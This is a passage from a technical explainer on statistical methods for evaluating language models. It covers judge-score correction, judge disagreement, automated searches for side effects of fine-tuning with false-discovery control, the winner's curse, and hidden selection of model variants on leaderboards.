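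In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learn a curve that predicts an expensive rater's score from the judge's score and, optionally, the response's length. They then add the average remaining error, as above. The chance of labelling a response may depend on the judge's score and other recorded features, but not on anything else related to the true score. In their main experiment, five model configurations answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 replacing human raters. Intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

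These coverage figures leave out a configuration that gave deliberately unhelpful responses. A curve learned on the ordinary model overestimated its scores by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking the curve on 50 to 200 labelled responses from each new configuration. The check caught this failure easily, but it could miss smaller ones. The judge's error of 4 points on the new model's medical responses would be significant in a sample of 200 only about half the time. Estimating and subtracting the error in every cell is therefore safer than doing so only when a test detects it. The check also covers only the average for a configuration, so errors in opposite directions on medicine and coding could cancel.

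They also found that on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini's scores for its own code were too high by 0.065 even after conversion (P = 0.006). So the company should not use the fine-tuned model as the judge when comparing it with the original.

Learning a curve can give much more precise results than correcting yes/no verdicts. On 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, Landesberg and Narayan's intervals extended 1.5 points either side of the estimate, compared with 13.5 for the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. However, the curve depends on the labelled responses having the right mix. When they changed the share of wins among the labelled pairs from 51% to 30% or 70%, the curve's estimates were off by 14 points, while the correction's bias stayed below 1 point.

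In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) allow for raters who differ from the target population and sometimes decline to rate. They train one model to predict human ratings, using the LLM judge's rating as an input, and another to reweight the ratings they have. Whether a rating is missing may depend on recorded characteristics of the rater and the text. Given those characteristics, ratings must have the same distribution among the raters as in the target population. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over settings that vary in the amount of selection and the quality of the judge.

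| Method | Simulated data | PRISM (helpfulness) | DICES (harmfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++, which assumes random labels | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, which assumes random labels | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The conversations in PRISM and DICES are real, but GPT-5 produced the ratings treated as human in PRISM, and the researchers simulated the missing ratings in both datasets. Selective labelling makes methods that assume items are labelled at random very unreliable. The doubly robust intervals are far better, but on DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings, they still missed the true value about one time in seven.

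*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that people label a random sample of responses, but aims to need fewer labels. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled data. A stratified version groups responses by the judge's confidence, applies the method separately to each group, and assumes that people label a random sample within each group. On a dataset of unsafe responses, when labels were scarce, the stratified version reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% compared with the best competing method. The version without groups reduced it by about 9%.

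The restrictions achieve this by accepting a little bias to reduce variance. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for a single failure rate, but it is riskier for a gap between topics, because the biases in the four cells may not cancel and a lower mean squared error does not guarantee that intervals have the right coverage.

Shen and colleagues also show how many labels a judge can save without such restrictions. Even with unlimited judge scores, the variance for a given number of labels falls only by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between judge and human scores. In the invented example, this fraction is about 0.69 for the new model's medical responses, so the company would still need about 31% as many labels as it would without a judge.

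### When judges disagree with each other

Without human labels, the result can depend on which judge the company chooses. Messing uses the term Total Evaluation Error for the combined uncertainty from items, judges, prompt wordings and other choices, and estimates how much comes from each source with a mixed-effects model. One application used 141 responses by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges scored each response under several wordings of their instructions.

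| Source | Share of the variance of the benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Wordings that affect judges differently | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions overall | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges account for 73% of the variance, and this share ranges from 68% to 83% when Messing leaves out one judge at a time. The responses cover only 36 prompts, so the exact shares could easily differ on the full benchmark. Averaging over three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

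A strict judge that is equally strict with both versions matters less to the company, because its strictness mostly cancels in the difference. What remains is each judge's tendency to favour a particular version. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this with 350,000 judgments of up to 59 systems (models with different prompts) by nine judges. The variance of a system's score relative to the others is

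(system-by-item variance)/items + (system-by-judge variance)/judges + terms divided by both

The second term does not depend on the number of items, so adding items cannot reduce it. With one judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the smallest detectable difference between two systems on a five-point scale was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with 80. It would still be about 0.48 with unlimited items.

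For a gap between topics, the relevant variation is how much the gap changes from judge to judge. If the gap had a standard deviation of 3 points across judges, the company's standard error would be 4.8 points with one judge and 4.1 with three, calculated in the same way as for the run deviation earlier.

The scoring method can matter more than the number of judges. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a conventional level of reliability fell from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, they hardly disagreed about the systems. But they favoured whichever response came first, by 8.6 percentage points on average, so an evaluator has to run every comparison in both orders.

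Judges can agree and still be wrong, however. If every judge mistakes a hedged medical answer for a refusal, adding judges only makes the company more confident in a wrong estimate of the gap. Having humans label a random sample of responses in every cell solves both problems, because the corrected estimate approaches the human result whichever judge the company uses, and the choice of judge affects only its precision.

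### How prompt wording can matter so little and so much

Messing's figure of under 0.5% for wording seems to contradict research that finds models very sensitive to their prompts. Messing cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points, and Romanou and colleagues, who found that changes that kept a prompt's meaning explained about half of the variance in performance.

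The first explanation is that these studies varied the prompts given to different models. In the AILuminate analysis, the responses stayed the same and only the judges' instructions changed. The other two studies changed the prompts given to the tested models. A judge's scores can depend little on its instructions even when the tested model's answers depend heavily on how a question is worded.

The figure also includes only a wording's average effect across the three judges. A wording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient adds almost nothing to this figure, but it adds to the 12.4% for wordings that affect judges differently. Both kinds of effect can change the scores a company gets from a single judge.

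Finally, the share of variance due to wording depends on which wordings the researcher includes. Messing's analysis of MMLU has no judge, so the wordings are those given to the tested models. Four wordings that specified the task equally well accounted for 2.7% of the variance, including their interactions. Messing had left out a fifth that did not ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses were cut off before they reached one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. A 76-point difference between the best and worst formats is therefore compatible with a small variance among sensible ones. For its own estimate, the company should vary the judge's instructions only among wordings it would actually use, and check that they all define a refusal the same way.

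## Searching for unspecified changes in behaviour

So far the company has scored only refusals. Its fine-tuning could also have made answers shorter, added disclaimers or made the model less accurate, and a refusal score does not measure any of these changes. When nobody knows which behaviour changed or on which prompts, a language model can read responses from before and after fine-tuning and propose differences to test.

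### Proposing and testing a difference

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* describes a procedure that works roughly as follows.

1. Group related prompts into contexts, using existing categories or clusters of embeddings.
2. Run the original and the changed model on every prompt, and divide each context's prompts into two sets.
3. Show a language model about 20 responses from each version, all from the first set, and ask it to describe in at most 100 words how the versions differ.
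4. Give a second language model this description and one response from the second set, without revealing which version wrote it. The second model rates from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the original version.
5. Repeat step 4 for 80 to 400 responses, half from each version, and test whether the original version's responses get higher ratings.
6. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across contexts, with a false discovery rate of 5%.

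The strength of a description is its AUC, the chance that a random response from the original version gets a higher rating than a random one from the changed version. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one. With 120 responses, the estimated AUC of a useless description has a standard error of about 0.05.

Because the second model isn't shown which version wrote each response, a description of a made-up difference can pass only by chance. But passing shows only that the description helps to tell the versions apart. A description that makes three claims may pass even if only one of them is accurate.

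### What the search found

The researchers studied three interventions. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, edited ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B, and tested a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from Persona (statements a model might agree with), BOLD (the opening words of Wikipedia sentences) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

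| Intervention | Persona, 135 contexts | BOLD, 50 contexts | TruthfulQA, 15 contexts | Responses rated per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 120 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 200 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 400 |

One edit placed a man's last home in Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model then kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts. It also turned ordinary questions into questionnaires. Scores on the standard Persona benchmark, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", shifted by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, so the benchmark would have missed these changes.

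The Harry Potter model had no confirmed differences on Persona, even though that test used the most responses and could detect the smallest effects. On BOLD, the model left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors. Whether the search found any differences therefore depended on the choice of prompts.

The number of confirmed descriptions is a poor measure of how much a model changed, because it also depends on which model does the rating. For the edited model, the average number per prompt collection was 29 with the main rater and 14 and 17 with two other raters. Controlling the false discovery rate limits false findings but doesn't show how many real changes the search missed.

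As with paired differences, the company could check for false findings by comparing the old model with itself. The language-model calls would cost about 9 cents per description, or about $9 for 100 contexts. Generating the responses would cost extra.

### Tests with planted changes

To test whether the procedure misses real changes, the researchers also planted some. They instructed a Gemini model to answer as one of 36 kinds of person, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, a confirmed description from at least one of the 35 contexts about other personas matched the planted persona.

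This criterion is lenient. If the model that judged the matches had a false positive rate of 5%, and its errors were independent, 35 descriptions would produce at least one false match 83% of the time. The share of contexts with a match is more informative. It averaged 65%, and ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model under test rarely expressed even when instructed to, to 88% for a wish to influence the world. Planted personas are also easier to detect than most side effects. Their descriptions had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the three real interventions.

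In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, using changes that came from fine-tuning. They compared two search methods on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, then checked the proposed differences on 500 other prompts. One method has a language model describe the differences. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, and looks for features that it detects more often in one version's responses.

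Both methods found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The language-model method's description of this behaviour applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model every time. Neither method found that a second model had learned to assume its user was a woman. That model's responses to these prompts never stated the assumption, and few of the prompts called for it. Instead, both methods reported real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

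### Why adaptive searches need different tests

The procedure above fixes the number of responses before testing, but a search agent usually tries a few prompts, drops ideas that look unpromising and pursues the others. This uses fewer queries but makes ordinary P values invalid. If an agent tests for a nonexistent effect after each of five equal batches of responses and stops as soon as P is below 0.05, it will report the effect about 14% of the time, or about 19% with ten batches. The agent also chooses new hypotheses based on earlier results, so the tests can depend on each other in ways that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee doesn't cover.

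*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values instead. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against that hypothesis. You can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

Suppose the company suspects that its new model refuses more often when a prompt mentions a child. It runs both versions on such prompts and looks only at those where exactly one version refuses. If the fine-tuning has no effect on these prompts, the refusal is equally likely to come from either version. The company starts with $1, and on each prompt it bets half its money that the new model refused. A win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so on average it gains nothing if there is no effect. After ten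 wins and one loss it has 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5, or about $29.

In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 from $1 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise a gambler who stopped at $20 would make a profit on average. The company can therefore check its money after every prompt and report an effect as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. If it has only $15, it can run more prompts. This method has less power than an ordinary test with a fixed number of prompts. If the company had fixed the number at 11 in advance, a one-sided test would give P = 0.006 for the same results, while $29 is only as convincing as a P value of about 0.03.

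Madras and colleagues calculate a P value for each batch of new queries and convert it with

e = κ × P^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a P value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. The e-values from successive batches are then multiplied, so two such batches give 25.

### Controlling false discoveries in an adaptive search

eBH is a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that tests many hypotheses using e-values. It sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest and compares the kth with K/(αk), where α is the target false discovery rate. It then reports the last hypothesis whose e-value meets its threshold and all those before it. With 20 hypotheses and a target of 10%, the first four thresholds are 200, 100, 67 and 50. If the four largest e-values are 120, 90, 60 and 55 and the rest are below 10, only the fourth meets its threshold, so eBH reports the first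 four hypotheses.

Suppose eBH reports k findings. Each false finding adds 1/k to the false share and has an e-value, e, of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most α × e/K. The e-value of each true null hypothesis has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K true nulls, so the expected false share is at most α. This proof works however the hypotheses are related, but it needs K to be fixed in advance. If the agent decides how many hypotheses to test after seeing results, K may depend on the e-values, in which case the last step fails.

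It is safe to set K to the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. If the agent then tests only half that many, every threshold is twice as high as it would be with the actual number. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the actual number but restricts the search. In their experiments, the agent had to stop testing a hypothesis after three batches or once its e-value reached 50. In one version, it also chose what to test next without seeing any responses, knowing only whether each e-value was low, medium or high. The guarantee used in these experiments holds with a probability of about 97% on average.

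The researchers looked for patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as which recipes a language model makes longer in French than in English, or when an image model draws mostly cats of one colour. They estimated the false discovery rate by trying to replicate each finding with 100 new queries. The table shows the average rates for five ordinary search methods, alone and with eBH at a target of 10%.

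| Search method | Text tasks | Text tasks, with eBH | Image tasks | Image tasks, with eBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 93% | 1% | 67% | 19% |
| Fixed range of probes | 70% | 2% | 67% | 7% |
| Fixed range of probes, repeated | 63% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 2% | 53% | 10% |

Without a statistical test, about a quarter to a half of the investigator agent's discoveries were false, even though it keeps a research log and adapts its queries. Adding eBH greatly reduced the false discovery rates but cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, partly because half the queries went to testing. The 19% rate in the table is above the target, although its interval runs from 4% to 34%. Madras and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

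DISCO's false discovery rates were at most 1%. It made about 7 confirmed discoveries per run on both text and image tasks, compared with just over 4 for a similar search with K set to its maximum. But a simpler method did about as well. It reported each hypothesis as soon as that hypothesis's e-value was large enough, without correcting for the number of hypotheses. It made 7.9 confirmed discoveries per run on text tasks and 5.9 on image tasks, also with false discovery rates of about 1%.

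The simpler method is risky when real patterns are rare, and it exceeded the target in simulations of that case. If only 5 of 100 hypotheses are true and each test has a 10% false positive rate, the method could report 9 or 10 false findings alongside the 5 true ones. Real patterns may well be rare in an audit for unexpected side effects, so the company should use a correction for multiple testing.

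The company could search for differences between its two models by calculating each batch's P value from paired differences. Every batch would need new templates, because if two batches shared templates that happened to favour the hypothesis, multiplying their e-values would count the same chance effect twice.

### The winner's curse

Even if a difference is real, the largest estimate in a search is probably too large, a problem called the winner's curse. Suppose the fine-tuning raises refusals by 6 points in each of 20 topics, and each topic's estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points. The largest of 20 independent estimates will exceed the true effect by 4.9 points on average, so the company would report a rise of about 10.9 points for that topic.

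The usual 95% interval for the winning topic contains the true effect only about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰). One remedy is simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to contain all 20 true effects at once with 95% probability. These extend 7.9 points either side of the estimate instead of 5.1, so the interval for the winning topic would run from about 3 to 19 points. Simultaneous intervals remain valid however the company chooses the topic.

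It is often better to collect new data. With 120 new templates on the winning topic, the company would get an unbiased estimate and could use the ordinary margin of 5.1 points. With about 50, the interval would be as wide as the simultaneous interval, but the estimate would not be inflated.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a less severe adjustment, called the zoom correction, that needs no new data. A topic whose estimate is far below the largest had almost no chance of being the winner, so it should hardly affect the winner's interval. The method builds a joint region for all the true effects that concentrates on the topics with the largest estimates, then takes the winner's interval from that region. The estimates need not be independent. If one topic's estimate is far above all the others, the result is close to the ordinary interval.

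The zoom correction would not help in this example. Its simple version gives a better lower limit than the simultaneous interval only if the lowest estimate is more than four simultaneous margins (about 31 points here) below the highest. Twenty estimates of the same effect would typically span only about 10 points. The correction is more useful when the standard errors are small compared with the differences between topics.

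A significance threshold causes a milder version of the same problem. For the Harry Potter model, a description needed an estimated AUC of about 0.57 to pass on BOLD, so a description with a true AUC of 0.55 could pass only if its AUC was overestimated. The descriptions that passed had an average AUC of 0.588 in their own contexts and 0.551 in others. Some of that drop may come from selection rather than from real differences between contexts.

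### Hidden selection among model variants

Readers can correct for a search only if they know about it. A developer may test many variants of a model and publish only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before one release. They ask how many hidden variants a developer could have tested without undermining a published lead.

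The answer depends on how similar the variants' scores are. A lucky score is much more likely among 27 very different models than among 27 near-copies. Outsiders can't see the variants, so Yang and Chen calculate the largest number of variants that a lead could withstand for each assumed minimum correlation between the scores.

They applied this to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For 391 of them, the lead was not significant even without correcting for hidden variants. The first-placed model's lead was one of the three exceptions, with a z of 2.61. Without assumptions about correlation, this lead would remain significant with up to 11 hidden variants. For it to remain significant with 27, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other quantities. This condition is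 demanding because, in each public model family that they measured on comparable scores, the least similar pair had a correlation of at most 0.79. The figure of 27 comes from a different platform, so the audit does not show that this developer hid anything.

The correlation must be calculated for the score that determines the ranking. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 over all questions pooled but 0.46 for the average of two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the variance in that average.

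The same selection could produce the company's gap between medicine and coding. Suppose it had fine-tuned 27 versions with the same true gap, tested them on the same prompts and published only the largest estimated gap. If each estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points and the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the published gap would exceed the true gap by about 5 points on average. The company should report how many versions it tested and how it chose one, or test the chosen version again on new prompts.

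### What a confirmed difference covers

A list of confirmed differences can contain the same finding many times. Of the 135 descriptions of the reasoning-trained model on Persona, 108 passed, but many described the same change, such as staying on topic or analysing the question step by step. The false discovery rate is a share of descriptions, not of distinct changes. If 95 descriptions restate one real change and 5 others each report a different false one, only 5% of the descriptions are false, but five of the six distinct findings are wrong. The procedure groups descriptions that lead to similar ratings of the same responses. The company should count these groups and retest one description from each on new data.

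A confirmed difference also applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it. Every Persona prompt asked whether the model would make a given statement, so the findings may not apply when a user raises the same subject in conversation. Similarly, Madras and colleagues' replication does not show whether a pattern would hold for prompts generated in a different way. If a language model writes all the company's prompts about children's doses in the voice of a worried parent, the company should also test questions from nurses, or ask a different model or a person to write some of the prompts.

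Held-out prompts are not fresh data if they share templates with the prompts given to the first language model. As in the earlier search for affected prompts, the company should hold out whole templates. It should then write new templates to test any finding it intends to publish.
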